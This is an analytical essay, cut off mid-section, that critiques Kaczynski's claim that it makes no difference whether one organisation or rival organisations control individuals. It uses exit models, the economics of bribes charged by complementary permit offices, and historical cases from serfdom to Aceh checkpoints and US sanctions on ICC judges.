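# Whether Power over Individuals Needs a Single Organisation or Can Be Held by a Network of Rivals

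## The question, its origin and the terms it needs

Technological control of individuals means the use of surveillance, automated decisions, exclusion from services and physical force to determine what happens to people. One organisation can hold all of these tools, as a one-party state does when it runs both the police and the workplaces. The tools can also be spread across several organisations, each with its own business and some rivalry with the others. Liberal political thought has long treated the first arrangement as the dangerous one, on the grounds that separate holders of power will check one another and leave the people under them more freedom. James Madison made this case for the parts of a government, and Friedrich Hayek made it for employers in a market. On this view, a person is safer when police forces, banks and employers are under separate control than when one organisation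 runs them all.

*Industrial Society and Its Future* (FC, 1995) treats the distinction between a single organisation and a network of rivals as unimportant. FC was the pen name of Theodore Kaczynski, a former assistant professor of mathematics who killed three people and injured 23 with bombs between 1978 and 1995. He got the text printed by threatening to send another bomb, "with intent to kill", unless The New York Times or The Washington Post published it. The US Attorney General and the director of the FBI recommended publication, and the Post printed the whole text on 19 September 1995. In it, Kaczynski writes that "we've had to kill people" to make a lasting impression on the public.

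### Paragraph 163

The passage that matters is one numbered paragraph out of more than two hundred, and it opens with a condition. Suppose that industrial society survives a crisis which Kaczynski expected to resolve itself within 40 to 100 years, and that it survives by making people too docile to threaten it. Nothing would then stand in the way of technology, he thinks, until it reached "complete control over everything on Earth". He makes three claims about that outcome:

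- The controlling system may be one monolithic organisation, or it may be several organisations that both cooperate and compete. Human freedom will mostly have vanished in either case.
- Individuals and small groups will be powerless against large organisations that possess surveillance, physical coercion, and psychological and biological means of manipulation.
- Only a small number of people will have any real power, and even they will probably have very little freedom, because rules will bind their behaviour too.

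Kaczynski asserts all this but argues for almost none of it. He supports the picture of cooperating rivals by remarking that governments and corporations already behave that way ("just as today"), and the claim about the powerful by remarking that politicians and executives keep their posts only while they stay within narrow limits. Both are analogies with the America of 1995. The first shows that organisations can cooperate and compete at once, which nobody doubted, but it gives no reason to think that such a group would leave people as helpless as a single organisation would. He assumes that individuals are powerless by supposing that the organisations have "supertechnology" and that nobody else does.

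Paragraph 95 of the FC manifesto comes closer to an argument. Kaczynski claims there that a society's economy and technology affect how free people are more than its laws or political system do. He writes that monarchs ruled most Indian nations in New England and dictators ruled many cities of Renaissance Italy, yet one "gets the impression" that people in these places had far more personal freedom than modern Americans. Part of his explanation is that the rulers had no organised police, fast communications, cameras or files on ordinary citizens, so people could easily evade them. He has a point, since a ruler who cannot find people cannot control them, whatever the constitution. But an impression from reading is weak evidence, and he compares rulers with weak tools to rulers with strong ones. To learn whether the number of organisations matters, one has to compare societies that have the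 same tools but different numbers of organisations. It would also be odd to value limits on concentration if concentration made no difference, yet Kaczynski concedes in the next paragraph that a free press is a "very important tool for limiting concentration of political power", though of little use to the average citizen.

Much of the remaining support for his claim comes from his definition of freedom. In paragraph 94 he writes that a person is not free if anyone else, and especially a large organisation, has power over them, however benevolent or permissive that power may be. By this standard, one benevolent organisation and several rival ones abolish freedom equally, so his claim that it makes no difference which form power takes is true almost by definition. It is also much less interesting. Someone who fears prison, hunger or the loss of a livelihood wants to know which arrangement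 makes these likelier, and they cannot learn that from the definition.

The philosopher Ole Martin Moen (2019) argues in *The Unabomber's Ethics* that Kaczynski bases his conclusions throughout his work on ethical standards that he neither states nor defends. For instance, Kaczynski treats a helpless person's exposure to industrial pollution as a grave wrong, but thinks that "primitive man" could accept disease stoically. Moen asks why people in industrial societies could not be stoical as well.

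Why would anyone regard the number of organisations as a detail? Kaczynski's reading suggests an answer. Fleming (2024), in *Searching for Ecoterrorism*, worked through Kaczynski's journals, drafts and letters, including copies of papers that the FBI took from his cabin, and concluded that he derived his critique of technology mainly from the French sociologist Jacques Ellul. Ellul regarded technology as a single whole that drives itself forward and absorbs human beings as it goes, as Doug Hill explains in an essay for The Society Pages. (Fleming traces Kaczynski's ideas about human nature elsewhere, to the popular science of Desmond Morris, Martin Seligman and, it appears, René Dubos.)

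Fleming's summary of the manifesto in UnHerd's *Is anti-tech terrorism the wave of the future?* (2021) begins with the claim that modern technology forms an "indivisible, self-perpetuating 'system'" outside human control. Anyone who starts from this claim will see governments and firms as parts of one system and care little whether they answer to the same authority. A liberal starts from the separate organisations, but neither starting point is evidence of whether power over individuals needs a single organisation.

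Kaczynski's crimes are not evidence on the matter either. Moen admits that discussing ideas someone spread by violence may help to make violence an effective way of getting ideas across. He thinks the discussion is justified because the ideas are already widely known, and the worst situation is one in which people know them and nobody criticises them. A further reason to discuss paragraph 163 is that its claims concern how organisations behave towards people, and they can be checked against many states, firms and alliances, none of which Kaczynski examined in any detail. No organisation in history has had the tools he imagined, so historical cases can show only how one organisation and several have differed with the tools they had. Any conclusion about whether that difference would survive much better tools is a further inference.

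### What the terms mean

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs adapt a definition from the sociologist Max Weber: power is an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. The question about individuals needs a narrower term, *power over an individual*, which means the ability to decide what happens to a person whatever that person wants.

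The closing words, "whatever that person wants", make the definition cover manipulation. Kaczynski expects propaganda to make people want the decisions that others have already made for them. Under the definition, those others have power over a person even when that person wants the outcome, provided it would have been the same had the person wanted something else. The definition also leaves open who holds the power. Suppose that ten banks are the only lenders in a country. No single bank can keep a family from getting a mortgage, but all ten together can. So a group may hold a power that none of its members holds, and much of the disagreement between Kaczynski and the liberals is about how often rivals like these banks act as a single organisation would.

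A *single organisation* is one body whose parts answer to one final authority. A *network of rivals* is several organisations with separate final authorities that compete in some matters and cooperate in others. The difference shows when two parts disagree about what to do with a particular person. In a single organisation somebody can settle the dispute and make both obey, whereas in a network nobody can, so the two must bargain, fight or go their own ways.

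Many real arrangements lie between the two, and the test sorts them matter by matter:

- In a cartel, a group of firms that agree on prices or on whom to serve, each firm keeps its own final authority and can walk out. A cartel is therefore a network of rivals, however closely its members cooperate while the agreement holds.
- A federation is a single organisation wherever the central government has the last word and a network wherever the member states have it. In the United States a person who wants a driving licence deals with one of fifty states, and a person who wants a visa deals with the federal government.
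- Firms under one state are rivals of one another, but the state can overrule them all. If a bank closes an account because the government has put the customer on a sanctions list, the final authority is the government. If the bank closes it because the customer is unprofitable, the final authority is the bank, and another bank may take the customer on.

Kaczynski's own example of a fragmented system, the government and corporations of his day, is a case of firms under one state. It is a poor example of a network because the government makes the law for the corporations.

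The number of organisations that hold power is separate from the number of people in charge. In this report, the *elite* are the few people who direct those organisations. A network of eight firms might have an elite of forty, and so might a dictatorship. Stead and Hobbs define extreme power concentration as "a single actor or small group of actors" severely disempowering a majority of people, in a way that becomes entrenched and that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. That definition suits a general warning about AI, but it covers both a single organisation and a network of rivals without distinguishing them, so it cannot be used to decide which is worse.

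Their definition contains most of what a comparison has to measure. The *danger* of an arrangement has four parts: how likely it is to come about, how many people it reaches, how badly it treats them, and how long it lasts. If each part had a number, we could multiply the four. An arrangement half as likely as another but four times as lasting would then be twice as dangerous, other things equal. But bad treatment has no agreed unit, and the same regime can be savage in one decade and merely stifling in the next, so the two forms have to be compared part by part. Each may well be more dangerous than the other on some parts.

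Paragraph 174 of Kaczynski's FC manifesto shows why the treatment of people needs its own heading. There he imagines a tiny elite in control of machines that can do all work. A ruthless elite might exterminate everyone else, a humane one might reduce the birth rate until the rest died out, and a soft-hearted one might feed, house and entertain them all. Anyone left alive under these elites would be equally unfree by Kaczynski's definition of freedom, but the harm done would differ greatly by any measure.

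### Four questions

Kaczynski thinks it makes no difference whether a single organisation or a network of rivals holds power over individuals. He can be right only if the network can match the single organisation in four respects. To disagree with him, the liberal needs the network to fall short in just one of these, although it matters a great deal which one.

The obvious reason to doubt that rivals can impose control is that people will leave. *Exit* means leaving one power holder for another, or for none, with consequences the person can bear. Kaczynski offers a partial reply in paragraph 73. No law makes anyone work for an employer, he writes, but there is little wild land left and the economy has room for only so many small businesses, so most people can survive only as somebody's employee. This shows that people cannot easily do without employers altogether, but not that they cannot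 leave a particular employer, which is the freedom the liberal has in mind. Whether rivals can impose control depends largely on whether they are *substitutes*, of whom a person needs only one, or *complements*, of whom a person needs every one. Rival employers are substitutes, so a person refused by one can try the others. Offices that must all approve a permit are complements, so any one of them can veto it.

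Even where exit exists, rivals might close it through *collusion*, an open or tacit agreement not to compete in some matter. They might also close it without agreeing on anything. If many lenders use the same credit score, they may all refuse the same applicant. This is *outcome homogenisation*, in which many separate organisations turn the same person away because they decide in the same way. Kaczynski writes that his organisations will both cooperate and compete, but he never considers when they would cooperate against a person and when they would compete for that person's work, money or loyalty, although the person's chance of exit depends on which they do.

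Networks and single organisations may also differ in how long they last. A network may end because its members fall out, or because one of them absorbs the rest to form a single organisation. A single organisation has no outside rival to bring it down, but it may decay from within, and when it fails it fails everywhere at once. Rivalry might even help an arrangement last, as with the three superstates George Orwell imagined, whose constant war kept all three in place. The worry is *lock-in*, an arrangement of power that has become very hard to change from inside or outside. Fleming quotes Kaczynski as suggesting that an industrial system under dictators "may be preferable", because dictatorships have usually proved inefficient and are more likely to break down. So Kaczynski thought the form of a technological society affects how long it lasts. His claim that even the powerful will have little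 freedom is also relevant to lock-in, because an elite that cannot change course cannot dismantle what it runs.

The final question is whether a lasting and well-coordinated network could do as much harm as a single organisation. Showing that the two have equal control over people would not answer it. A single organisation can apply one cruel policy to everyone at once, and its victims have nowhere to flee and no outside power to appeal to. Rivals may treat people better to win them over. But they may also inflict harms that a sole ruler has less reason to inflict, above all war with one another, in which they conscript the people they control and bomb the people their rivals control.

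## When being able to leave protects a person

A person's ability to leave a power holder limits what it can do to them. Let *S* be the value of staying, *A* the value of the best alternative, and *C* the value lost in the move itself, all as the person judges them and in the same unit. If the power holder takes away an amount *x*, staying is worth *S* − *x* and leaving is worth *A* − *C*. The person stays as long as *S* − *x* is at least *A* − *C*, so the most the power holder can take without losing them is *S* − *A* + *C*.

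Suppose a job is worth 100 to a worker, the next best job is worth 90, and moving costs 15. The employer can cut wages, lengthen hours or tolerate a bullying foreman until the worker has lost 100 − 90 + 15 = 25. Beyond this limit, the worker is better off leaving. If a rival factory closes and the next best job is now worth only 60, the limit rises to 55, though the employer has done nothing. A higher cost of moving also raises the limit, which is one reason a worker who lives in a company house has to be careful.

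At the limit the worker keeps *A* − *C*, which is 75 before the rival factory closes and 45 afterwards. This floor does not depend on how good the job was to begin with. A worker with a generous employer and poor alternatives is well off only as long as the employer chooses to be generous.

### One employer and all employers

Hayek's case for many employers is, in effect, that they keep *A* high. In *The Constitution of Liberty*, he argues that an employer cannot normally coerce anyone, because he can remove only one of many opportunities to earn a living. Dismissal may hurt, but it does not put the worker at the employer's command. Hayek contrasts the employer with the owner of the only spring in an oasis, who can demand whatever he likes from settlers who will otherwise die of thirst. A state that owns all the means of production and employs everyone is in the position of the spring's owner,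 and Hayek quotes Trotsky's remark that opposition there means "death by slow starvation". He had earlier made a similar argument in *The Road to Serfdom*, granting that private wealth can be an instrument of coercion but denying that it is ever "control over the whole life of a person".

On this argument, people's freedom depends on property having enough separate owners that no particular owner is indispensable to them, rather than on owning property themselves.

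Hayek admits exceptions. When unemployment is acute, an employer can use the threat of dismissal to make workers do things they never agreed to, and the manager in a mining town can tyrannise a man he dislikes. A libertarian article in Mises Daily objects that the employer surely did not cause the unemployment, and that Hayek seems to give workers a right to stay employed. This may be a fair complaint about whom to blame, but it hardly affects the question of power, because dismissal harms a worker more when he has nowhere else to go, whoever caused the slump.

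I would put more weight on a different difficulty.

Hayek also writes that a man who takes a distasteful job to keep his family from starving is not coerced, even if only one employer will hire him, so long as nobody arranged his predicament to make him serve their ends. His definition of coercion therefore depends on intention, but someone can have power over another person without having planned to get it. If only one employer will hire the man, that employer decides whether his family eats.

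Hayek expects such cases to be rare in a prosperous competitive society, but the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks they are normal. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Understanding the claims about labor markets in debates on 'Private Government'*, she holds that the law and economics of employment make leaving viable for only a small minority of workers. This seems too strong as a claim about changing jobs, since millions of Americans quit their jobs every month, but it is more plausible as a claim about finding an employer who treats people very differently.

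A century before Hayek, Marx had accepted that a worker can change employers. *Wage Labour and Capital* contrasts the wage worker with the slave, whom one owner sells whole to another, and with the serf, who belongs to the soil. The worker can leave his employer as often as he chooses. But he lives by selling his labour, so he cannot leave "the whole class of buyers" unless he gives up his own existence. Marx and Hayek disagree about how much it matters that he must have an employer.

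The formula can express Marx's point. Suppose that life without any employer is worth 20 to our worker, and that moving still costs 15. One employer alone can take 25, but all employers together could take 100 − 20 + 15 = 95. Marx does not show that employers will act together, or that they can single anyone out. Trotsky's state could decide that a particular man would go hungry because of his opinions, whereas employers may do no more than ensure that he works for somebody.

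Employers could reach the same result without any agreement. Suppose every job is worth 90 to a worker and moving costs 15. Each employer can take 15 without losing its workers, leaving them with 75. Once all employers have done this, the best alternative is also worth 75, so each can take another 15, and this continues until a job is worth little more than having none. The economist Peter Diamond proved a similar result for shops in *A Model of Price Adjustment* (1971). If finding out each shop's price costs customers even a little, every shop ends up charging what a monopolist would.

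Wages in rich countries have not sunk to that level. One reason is that an employer who is short of staff can advertise a job worth 95, and workers who now have 75 will pay the 15 to get it. Diamond's shops could not attract customers this way, because customers learned a price only by visiting. So being able to leave protects people best when rivals want more of them and can advertise their terms, and it does little for someone no rival wants.

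Uniform terms also help protect people. Suppose a job is worth 100 here and 90 elsewhere, and moving costs half the workers 5 and the other half 40. An employer who has a single pay scale and wants to keep everybody can take only 15 from each worker, because the more mobile half would leave if it took more. Their ability to leave therefore protects the other half too. An employer who knows each worker's circumstances and sets terms individually can take 15 from the mobile workers and 50 from the others. Hayek recommended the same remedy for monopolists, requiring them to charge everyone the same price. The example also suggests that surveillance can increase power over individuals even where the number of rivals stays the same.

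G. A. Cohen, a Marxist philosopher, described a further gap between what one worker can do and what all workers can do. In *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983), he imagines ten people in a locked room with one heavy key. Anyone may pick up the key and leave, but the door will then shut for good on the other nine. If nobody tries, each of the ten is free to leave because nobody would stop them, but only because the others are not using the same freedom. Cohen calls the group collectively unfree. He thought British workers were in a similar position. Immigrants who arrived with very little had managed to open shops, and more workers could have done so, but the country could not have supported a shop for every worker. Kaczynski makes the same observation when he remarks that the economy has room for only so many small businesses, but he does not distinguish between individual and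 collective freedom.

Cohen's room shows that *A* can fall as more people leave. An alternative may be worth 90 to the first person who takes it and almost nothing to the ten-thousandth. Exit therefore protects a lone dissident much better than it protects a persecuted people. In July 1938 delegates from 32 countries met at Évian to discuss refugees from Nazi Germany, and almost none of them offered to take more. A famous physicist could still find a post abroad, but the existence of many separate governments did little to help most of the other refugees.

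### Whether a group can dominate when no member does

The philosophers who have argued most about this call themselves republicans, after the Roman idea that a free person has no master. They hold that someone dominates you if they have an unchecked power to interfere with your choices, even if they never use it, as a kind slave owner might not. Philip Pettit is the best known of them. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) explains what it is for a person to suffer domination by starting with the domination they may suffer when choosing among a particular set of options.

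On this view of choice, a competitive labour market appears safe, because no employer can take away a worker's other job options. Bryan (2022), in *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market*, reports that Pettit and Frank Lovett both treat free exchange in such markets as a model case of non-domination. Robert Taylor, another republican, would use antitrust policy and a grant of capital to every citizen to strengthen workers' ability to leave.

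Alex Gourevitch disagrees. In *Labor Republicanism and the Transformation of Work* (2013), he revives the ideas of nineteenth-century American reformers who wanted cooperatives to replace wage labour. He argues that workers who own no productive property have no reasonable alternative to selling their labour, since they cannot steal or count on charity, and, as in Cohen's example of the room, "even if some can become owners not all can". So they have many masters, who need not intend anything towards a particular worker and need only defend the unequal ownership of productive assets. Gourevitch calls this structural domination. Vrousalis (2020), in *The Capitalist Cage*, likewise holds that structural domination requires collective power but no joint agency or shared intentions. Jaarte applies the idea that a collective can dominate without being an agent to the democratic capitalist state.

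Cordelli (2026), in a talk at the Collège de France, asks whether private owners dominate simply by being owners, as slave masters do. She traces the claim to the economic premise that a few people hold the savings from past labour and that controlling those savings gives them control of workers through the labour market. That premise is true of some societies and less true of others, so structural domination ought to come in degrees too.

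A more general objection is that the idea implies that dominators are everywhere. Simpson (2017) argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that a people strong enough to resist its government must also be strong enough to dominate any individual. Lovett and Pettit defend the theory against him in *Preserving Republican Freedom*. Ingham and Lovett (2019) present the difficulty as a dilemma in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*. If the mere possibility of coordination gives a group power, then countless groups dominate each of us, because their members might coordinate against us. If that possibility does not give a group power, it is hard to see how the people can control their officials.

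Ten banks can jointly keep a family from getting a mortgage. One objection to calling this power is that any ten neighbours could jointly lock a man in his house, and it would be absurd to say that he lives under their power. But the neighbours would need a plot, a motive and a willingness to commit a crime, while the banks may turn the family down simply by following their usual lending rules. So a group can dominate a person when no member does, but only if its members act alike as a matter of course or can easily arrange to. Employers arrange it by agreement when they use blacklists or no-poach pacts, and automated systems can produce identical refusals without any agreement.

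Critics have also pressed Gourevitch on what makes an alternative "reasonable". Under Cohen's test, which Bryan adopts with some reservations, an alternative is unacceptable if it is both worse than the option taken and particularly bad. Serena Olsaretti suggests that any option that sacrifices a basic need is unacceptable. The exit formula needs a threshold of this sort. A power holder that can take 25 from a person who has plenty is a nuisance, but if the loss would leave a person without food or medicine, that person has no useful exit.

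Many republicans would fix this with a basic income, which makes it easier to live without an employer. Bryan doubts that it would be enough. A worker who leaves to start a business may come to depend on investors, or on Apple and Google, which set the terms on which apps get into their stores. Whole cities can depend on companies too. In 2017, 238 of them bid for Amazon's second headquarters, with offers that included tax breaks and renamed streets. Bryan's examples show that people who leave their employers can still be under someone else's power, although a person with an income and several possible investors is surely harder to push around than one with neither. A basic income also has the weakness that a single organisation pays it, so a state that can stop the payments gains some of the power that employers lose.

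### Lords who competed for peasants

Serfdom is a good test of whether being able to leave protects people, because there were many lords and they wanted one another's peasants. In *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970), the economist Evsey Domar proposed that a society can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work, but not all three. If land is free, a peasant can farm for himself and keep the whole crop. A landlord would have to pay him that much to stay, which would leave the landlord nothing to live on. Landowners who do not work can therefore survive where land is free only by stopping peasants from leaving.

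Domar's hypothesis runs counter to Hayek's reassurance. By reducing what a lord can take from a peasant who is free to leave, a good alternative gives the lord more to gain by stopping him. With the earlier figures, a lord can take 25 from a peasant whose cost of moving is 15. If the authorities hunt down runaways and that cost rises to 80, the lord can take 100 − 90 + 80 = 90.

Russia was Domar's main example. In the sixteenth century Muscovy conquered large areas of thinly settled land, and peasants moved there. Great landowners also lured peasants away from smaller landowners, as Hayek would expect of rivals. But the law increasingly restricted peasants' right to leave. A code of 1497 allowed them to go only in the two weeks around St George's Day in autumn, after paying a fee. Later decrees suspended even that right. The smaller landowners, who could not stop their richer rivals from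 taking their peasants, petitioned the tsar to remove the time limit on recovering runaways, and a code of 1649 did so.

The Black Death fits Domar's hypothesis less well. The plague killed at least a third of Europe's people between 1347 and 1351 and made labour scarce, which on his hypothesis should have led lords to tighten their control over peasants. English lords tried to do this through the Statute of Labourers of 1351, which held wages at their old level and punished workers who broke their contracts. But employers evaded the statute to get workers, and by 1500 serfdom had almost disappeared from England. In much of eastern Europe, lords eventually succeeded. A Polish statute of 1496 allowed only one peasant a year to leave a village, and heavier obligations followed. These restrictions came more than a century after the plague, so it cannot be the whole explanation in the east, where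 grain exports and weak towns also mattered. Domar recognised that abundant land does not produce serfdom unless the government cooperates.

Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky's model in *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011) allows for both outcomes. An employer can spend money on force as well as on wages, and force lowers what workers get if they refuse his terms. Force is most worthwhile to an employer who wants a lot of effort, because he would otherwise have to pay high wages for it. Scarcity of labour has two opposite effects. It raises the price of what workers produce, so employers want more effort and use more force, as Domar thought. It also improves what workers can get elsewhere, which makes force less worthwhile. Scarcity therefore increases coercion only if the first effect is stronger.

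The condition is exact in the model but very hard to check for the fourteenth century, so the model reconciles the two histories without proving why they differed. It does give a reason to compare the places a serf could flee to. In many parts of western Europe, a serf who reached a town and lived there for a year and a day became free. Towns were a different kind of power holder, with their own use for labour and little reason to return him. Eastern towns were fewer and weaker, and a peasant who ran away usually ended up on another lord's estate.

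England and Poland both had many lords, so the number of rivals cannot explain why English peasants became free and Polish ones did not. Polish nobles restricted peasants' ability to leave through a parliament they dominated, under a fairly weak king, so the restrictions did not require an autocrat like the tsar. They did require common rules about runaways and enough discipline to apply them, which a single organisation can impose by order but a network has to keep renewing.

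### What leaving requires now

A reform in the United Arab Emirates gives a cleaner test than medieval Europe can. Migrant workers there had generally needed their employer's permission to change employers. From 2011, the government let them change without it once their contracts had ended. Suresh Naidu, Yaw Nyarko and Shing-Yi Wang, in *Monopsony Power in Migrant Labor Markets* (2016), found that the earnings of migrants already in the country rose, and that firms kept more of them because fewer went home. This is what the formula predicts when *C* falls. However, firms wanted fewer new migrants and paid them less.

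Much of the difficulty of leaving a digital service comes from the user's data. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, a review of the consequences for human rights in the European Union, Marciniak (2026) notes that customers who have fitted their data, workflows, security processes and staff skills to one provider may find it expensive to change. European law gives people a right to transfer the personal data they have provided to one firm to another. That right does not cover everything the old firm has inferred about them, and it does not oblige the new firm to honour a good reputation earned elsewhere. Portability can also harm people with a bad debt or a criminal record, who may want to leave so that the record does not follow them.

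To leave a state, a person needs one government to let them out and another to let them in. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights recognises a right to leave any country but no general right to enter another. Nearly three million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, which they could do because West Germany treated them as its own citizens. The East German government ended the exodus by building the Berlin Wall. Most people who want to leave a repressive state have no neighbouring country that will treat them as citizens, and they may find it harder to be accepted by another country than to get out of their own.

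Even when leaving is easy and legal, it offers little protection if the next provider behaves like the last. Marciniak points out that the AI models on offer may all depend on the same cloud provider, chip supplier or distribution platform. A customer who switches models to escape a decision by the cloud company is then still subject to that decision. Similarly, a worker who leaves a warehouse that times every movement gains little by joining another that uses the same system. Just as a runaway serf had to find a town rather than another estate, people today need at least one power holder that wants them for different reasons than the one they are leaving.

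## When a person needs permission from several power holders at once

If an import licence needs stamps from two offices instead of one, the importer is worse off, even if the two offices are hostile to each other. A second employer makes a worker safer because the worker can leave one for the other. The two offices are complements, meaning the importer needs both, so he can't escape one by turning to the other.

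### Why separate offices charge more

Shleifer and Vishny (1993), in *Corruption*, modelled officials who sell permits for bribes. Each official can withhold something people need and sets whatever bribe brings in the most money. An organisation that controls all the officials sets their bribes together, while independent officials each set a bribe without regard to the others' takings. The underlying idea goes back at least to 1838, when the French economist Augustin Cournot showed that two monopolists, one selling copper and the other zinc to brass makers, would together charge more than a single owner of both metals.

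Suppose that 100 people would take a permit if it were free, and that each one-unit rise in the price deters one of them. At a total price of *P*, 100 − *P* people buy the permit. A single controller earns the most by charging 50, which brings in 2,500 from 50 people. At 49 or 51 it would collect 2,499.

If two offices must both approve, they could keep the total price at 50 by charging 25 each, and each would earn 1,250. But an office that expects the other to charge 25 does better by charging 37.5. Fewer people get through, but its earnings rise to 1,406 while the other's fall to 938. The second office then has reason to change its price too, and the two settle only when each charges about 33.3. The total price is then 66.7, only a third of the applicants get through, and each office earns 1,111, less than if both had charged 25.

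Each office chooses its own price *p* to maximise its takings, *p*(100 − *P*), where *P* is the sum of all the prices. By calculus, its takings peak when *p* equals 100 − *P*. With *n* offices in the same position, each charges 100/(*n* + 1), and the total is 100*n*/(*n* + 1).

| Independent controllers | Each charges | Total price | People who get through | Controllers' combined takings | Applicants' combined gain |
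|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 1,250 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 2,222 | 556 |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 1,600 | 200 |
| 9 | 10 | 90 | 10 | 900 | 50 |

When applicants need permission from four controllers instead of one, their gain (the value they put on the permit minus the price they pay for it) falls by 84%, and the controllers' combined income falls by 36%. This happens because a controller that drives an applicant away loses only its own fee and ignores the fees the others lose. Shleifer and Vishny add that the outcome is even worse if new agencies can set themselves up and demand a payment too.

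The same greed lowers bribes when the offices are substitutes, meaning that any one of them can issue the whole permit. If one office asks for 50, the applicant will go to another that asks for 40. The first office can win the applicant back by asking for 30, and this undercutting pushes the bribe towards zero. Shleifer and Vishny give the example of American passports, where an applicant asked for a bribe would go to another window.

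"Corruption", a 1993 paper by Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, argues that corruption did so much damage in post-Communist Russia because many bodies demanded bribes independently, with no single controller to restrain them. Under Soviet rule, the Communist Party punished officials who demanded more than the customary bribe. After 1991, a foreign investor might have to pay a ministry, the local government, the central bank and several other bodies, none of which could promise that the rest would be satisfied. Nobody has good figures for total bribes in either period, so the case illustrates the argument more than it tests it. Low bribes also did not mean that people were free. The same Party that kept bribes predictable could refuse a Jewish engineer an exit visa for ten years, and no payment would reverse the decision.

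### Truckers in Aceh

The best test of the model is Olken and Barron's (2009) study of Indonesian trucking, *The Simple Economics of Extortion*. Surveyors rode with truck drivers on 304 trips between the province of Aceh and the city of Medan, in neighbouring North Sumatra, and saw the drivers make more than 6,000 illegal payments to police, soldiers and weigh station attendants. A driver has to get past every checkpoint on the route, so the checkpoints are complements.

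A peace agreement in August 2005 had ended a long separatist war in Aceh, and the government was withdrawing more than 30,000 police and soldiers from the province. Their checkpoints closed as they left, while those in North Sumatra stayed. The study could treat the withdrawal almost as an experiment because it resulted from the peace agreement, not from the level of bribes.

The model shows what to look for. Take a road with four checkpoints, two of which close:

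- If each officer charges a customary 20 whatever the others do, the driver's total falls from 80 to 40.
- If one commander sets all the bribes, the total stays at 50. The remaining officers double their price from 12.5 to 25.
- If the officers set their prices independently, each raises his price from 20 to 33.3, and the total falls from 80 to 66.7.

Olken and Barron found the third pattern. As checkpoints disappeared, officers at the remaining ones charged more, but not enough to replace all the lost payments, so drivers paid less in total.

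Olken and Barron also found evidence of hold-up, which means exploiting someone who has already committed himself. Officers near the end of a journey could demand more, because a driver who had come that far would lose more by turning back. Officers also adjusted their demands to the truck and its cargo. At weigh stations, drivers could choose between different combinations of a fixed payment and a charge that rose with the excess weight. Economists usually associate such pricing schemes with airlines and telephone companies.

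This is strong evidence that power holders overcharge when a person needs permission from all of them and each sets its own price. It is weaker evidence that they shut people out, since the drivers nearly always got through and the bribes for a whole trip came to around 40 dollars. A government that wanted to keep a particular driver off the road would not have let him pay to pass.

### Bandits who settle down

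Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) applies a similar argument to whole countries. It compares roving bandits, who rob a place and move on, with a stationary bandit, who seizes a territory and taxes it. A village visited by many roving bands has to satisfy each of them. No band gains by leaving the villagers some grain to sow, because the next band will take it, so the villagers stop producing more than they can hide. A stationary bandit who keeps the other bands out collects more in the long run if he takes only a share each year.

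A ruler who takes half of every harvest has a reason to spend money on his subjects. A canal that costs him 1 is worth digging if it raises the harvest by more than 2. Olson calls this an encompassing interest. His example is Feng Yuxiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed heavily but suppressed roving bandits, and whose subjects apparently preferred him to them.

Olson's ruler is self-interested. He raises taxes until a further rise would shrink the economy so much that he collected less, just as the single controller of permits charges 50 and turns half the applicants away. He limits taxes in this way only if he expects to stay in power. Suppose a farm is worth 100 and yields 10 a year in tax. Ignoring interest, a ruler who expects to last eight years gets 80 by taxing it and 100 by confiscating it. Olson concludes that a ruler who expects a brief tenure will confiscate, and he thinks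 uncertain succession makes it hard for dictatorships to sustain good economic performance for more than a generation.

But a secure ruler may not plan for the long term. An 80-year-old dictator who fears no coup may still care little about what the country produces in 20 years. King Leopold II of Belgium had sole control of the Congo Free State from 1885 to 1908, with no rival inside it. As Adam Hochschild recounts in *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998), Leopold expected rubber from new plantations elsewhere to bring down the price of the Congo's wild rubber, so he wanted as much as possible quickly. His agents took women hostage until their husbands brought in the quota.

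Tyler Cowen makes a more basic objection in *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006). Much of Olson's argument treats the ruler as something like a profit-maximiser, and Cowen doubts that this describes Stalin or Mao. Mao ruled until he died, so he would have benefited from a richer China. Yet his Great Leap Forward caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people between 1959 and 1961, and the state kept exporting grain during it.

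I think Cowen's objection is the more damaging one for the question of power over individuals. The single controller leaves people something because it wants their money. It has no such motive towards a dissident or a minority it would rather be rid of, so in those cases the model gives no reason to prefer one power holder to many.

### Services that can each shut a person out

Most refusals in modern life cannot be reversed by paying more. A bank that closes an account because it thinks the customer is risky will not reopen it for a larger fee. The distinction between complements and substitutes still applies, but to the chance of getting permission rather than its price.

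Suppose that each of ten organisations has a 90% chance of accepting a given person, and that they decide independently. Someone who needs only one acceptance is almost certain to get it, since the chance that all ten refuse is one in ten billion. Someone who needs all ten has only about a 35% chance. The organisations are equally strict in both cases, but the independence of their decisions, which helps the first person, hurts the second.

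A person needs a bank account, a means of paying online, a phone and somewhere to live, and can usually choose among several suppliers of each. Suppliers of the same service are substitutes, but the services themselves are closer to complements, since a second bank account does not make up for having no phone. A person's security therefore depends mainly on the service with the fewest independent suppliers. If there are 30 banks but two card networks, another bank would do very little to help someone both networks refuse.

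When several people must approve an action, any one of them can block it. This endangers a person who needs their approval, but it can protect that person when a power holder needs it instead. To imprison someone for a serious crime, an American state normally needs a prosecutor who will bring the case, a judge who will let it proceed and a jury that will convict. If any of them refuses, the person goes free. Madison's separation of powers protects people in the same way, because anyone who wants to use force needs several officials to agree.

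### How the United States cut off judges in The Hague

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people for war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. The United States is not one of its 125 member states. In February 2025 President Trump signed an order allowing sanctions on people who help the court investigate Americans or citizens of certain allies, including Israel. The American government argues that the court exceeds its authority when it pursues officials of countries that never joined it. By August 2026, according to AP's *ICC slams US decision to sanction the court's president* (2026), the United States had sanctioned nine of the court's 18 judges, both deputy prosecutors, the former chief prosecutor and another member of the prosecution's staff.

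The effects on them went far beyond the loss of American visas:

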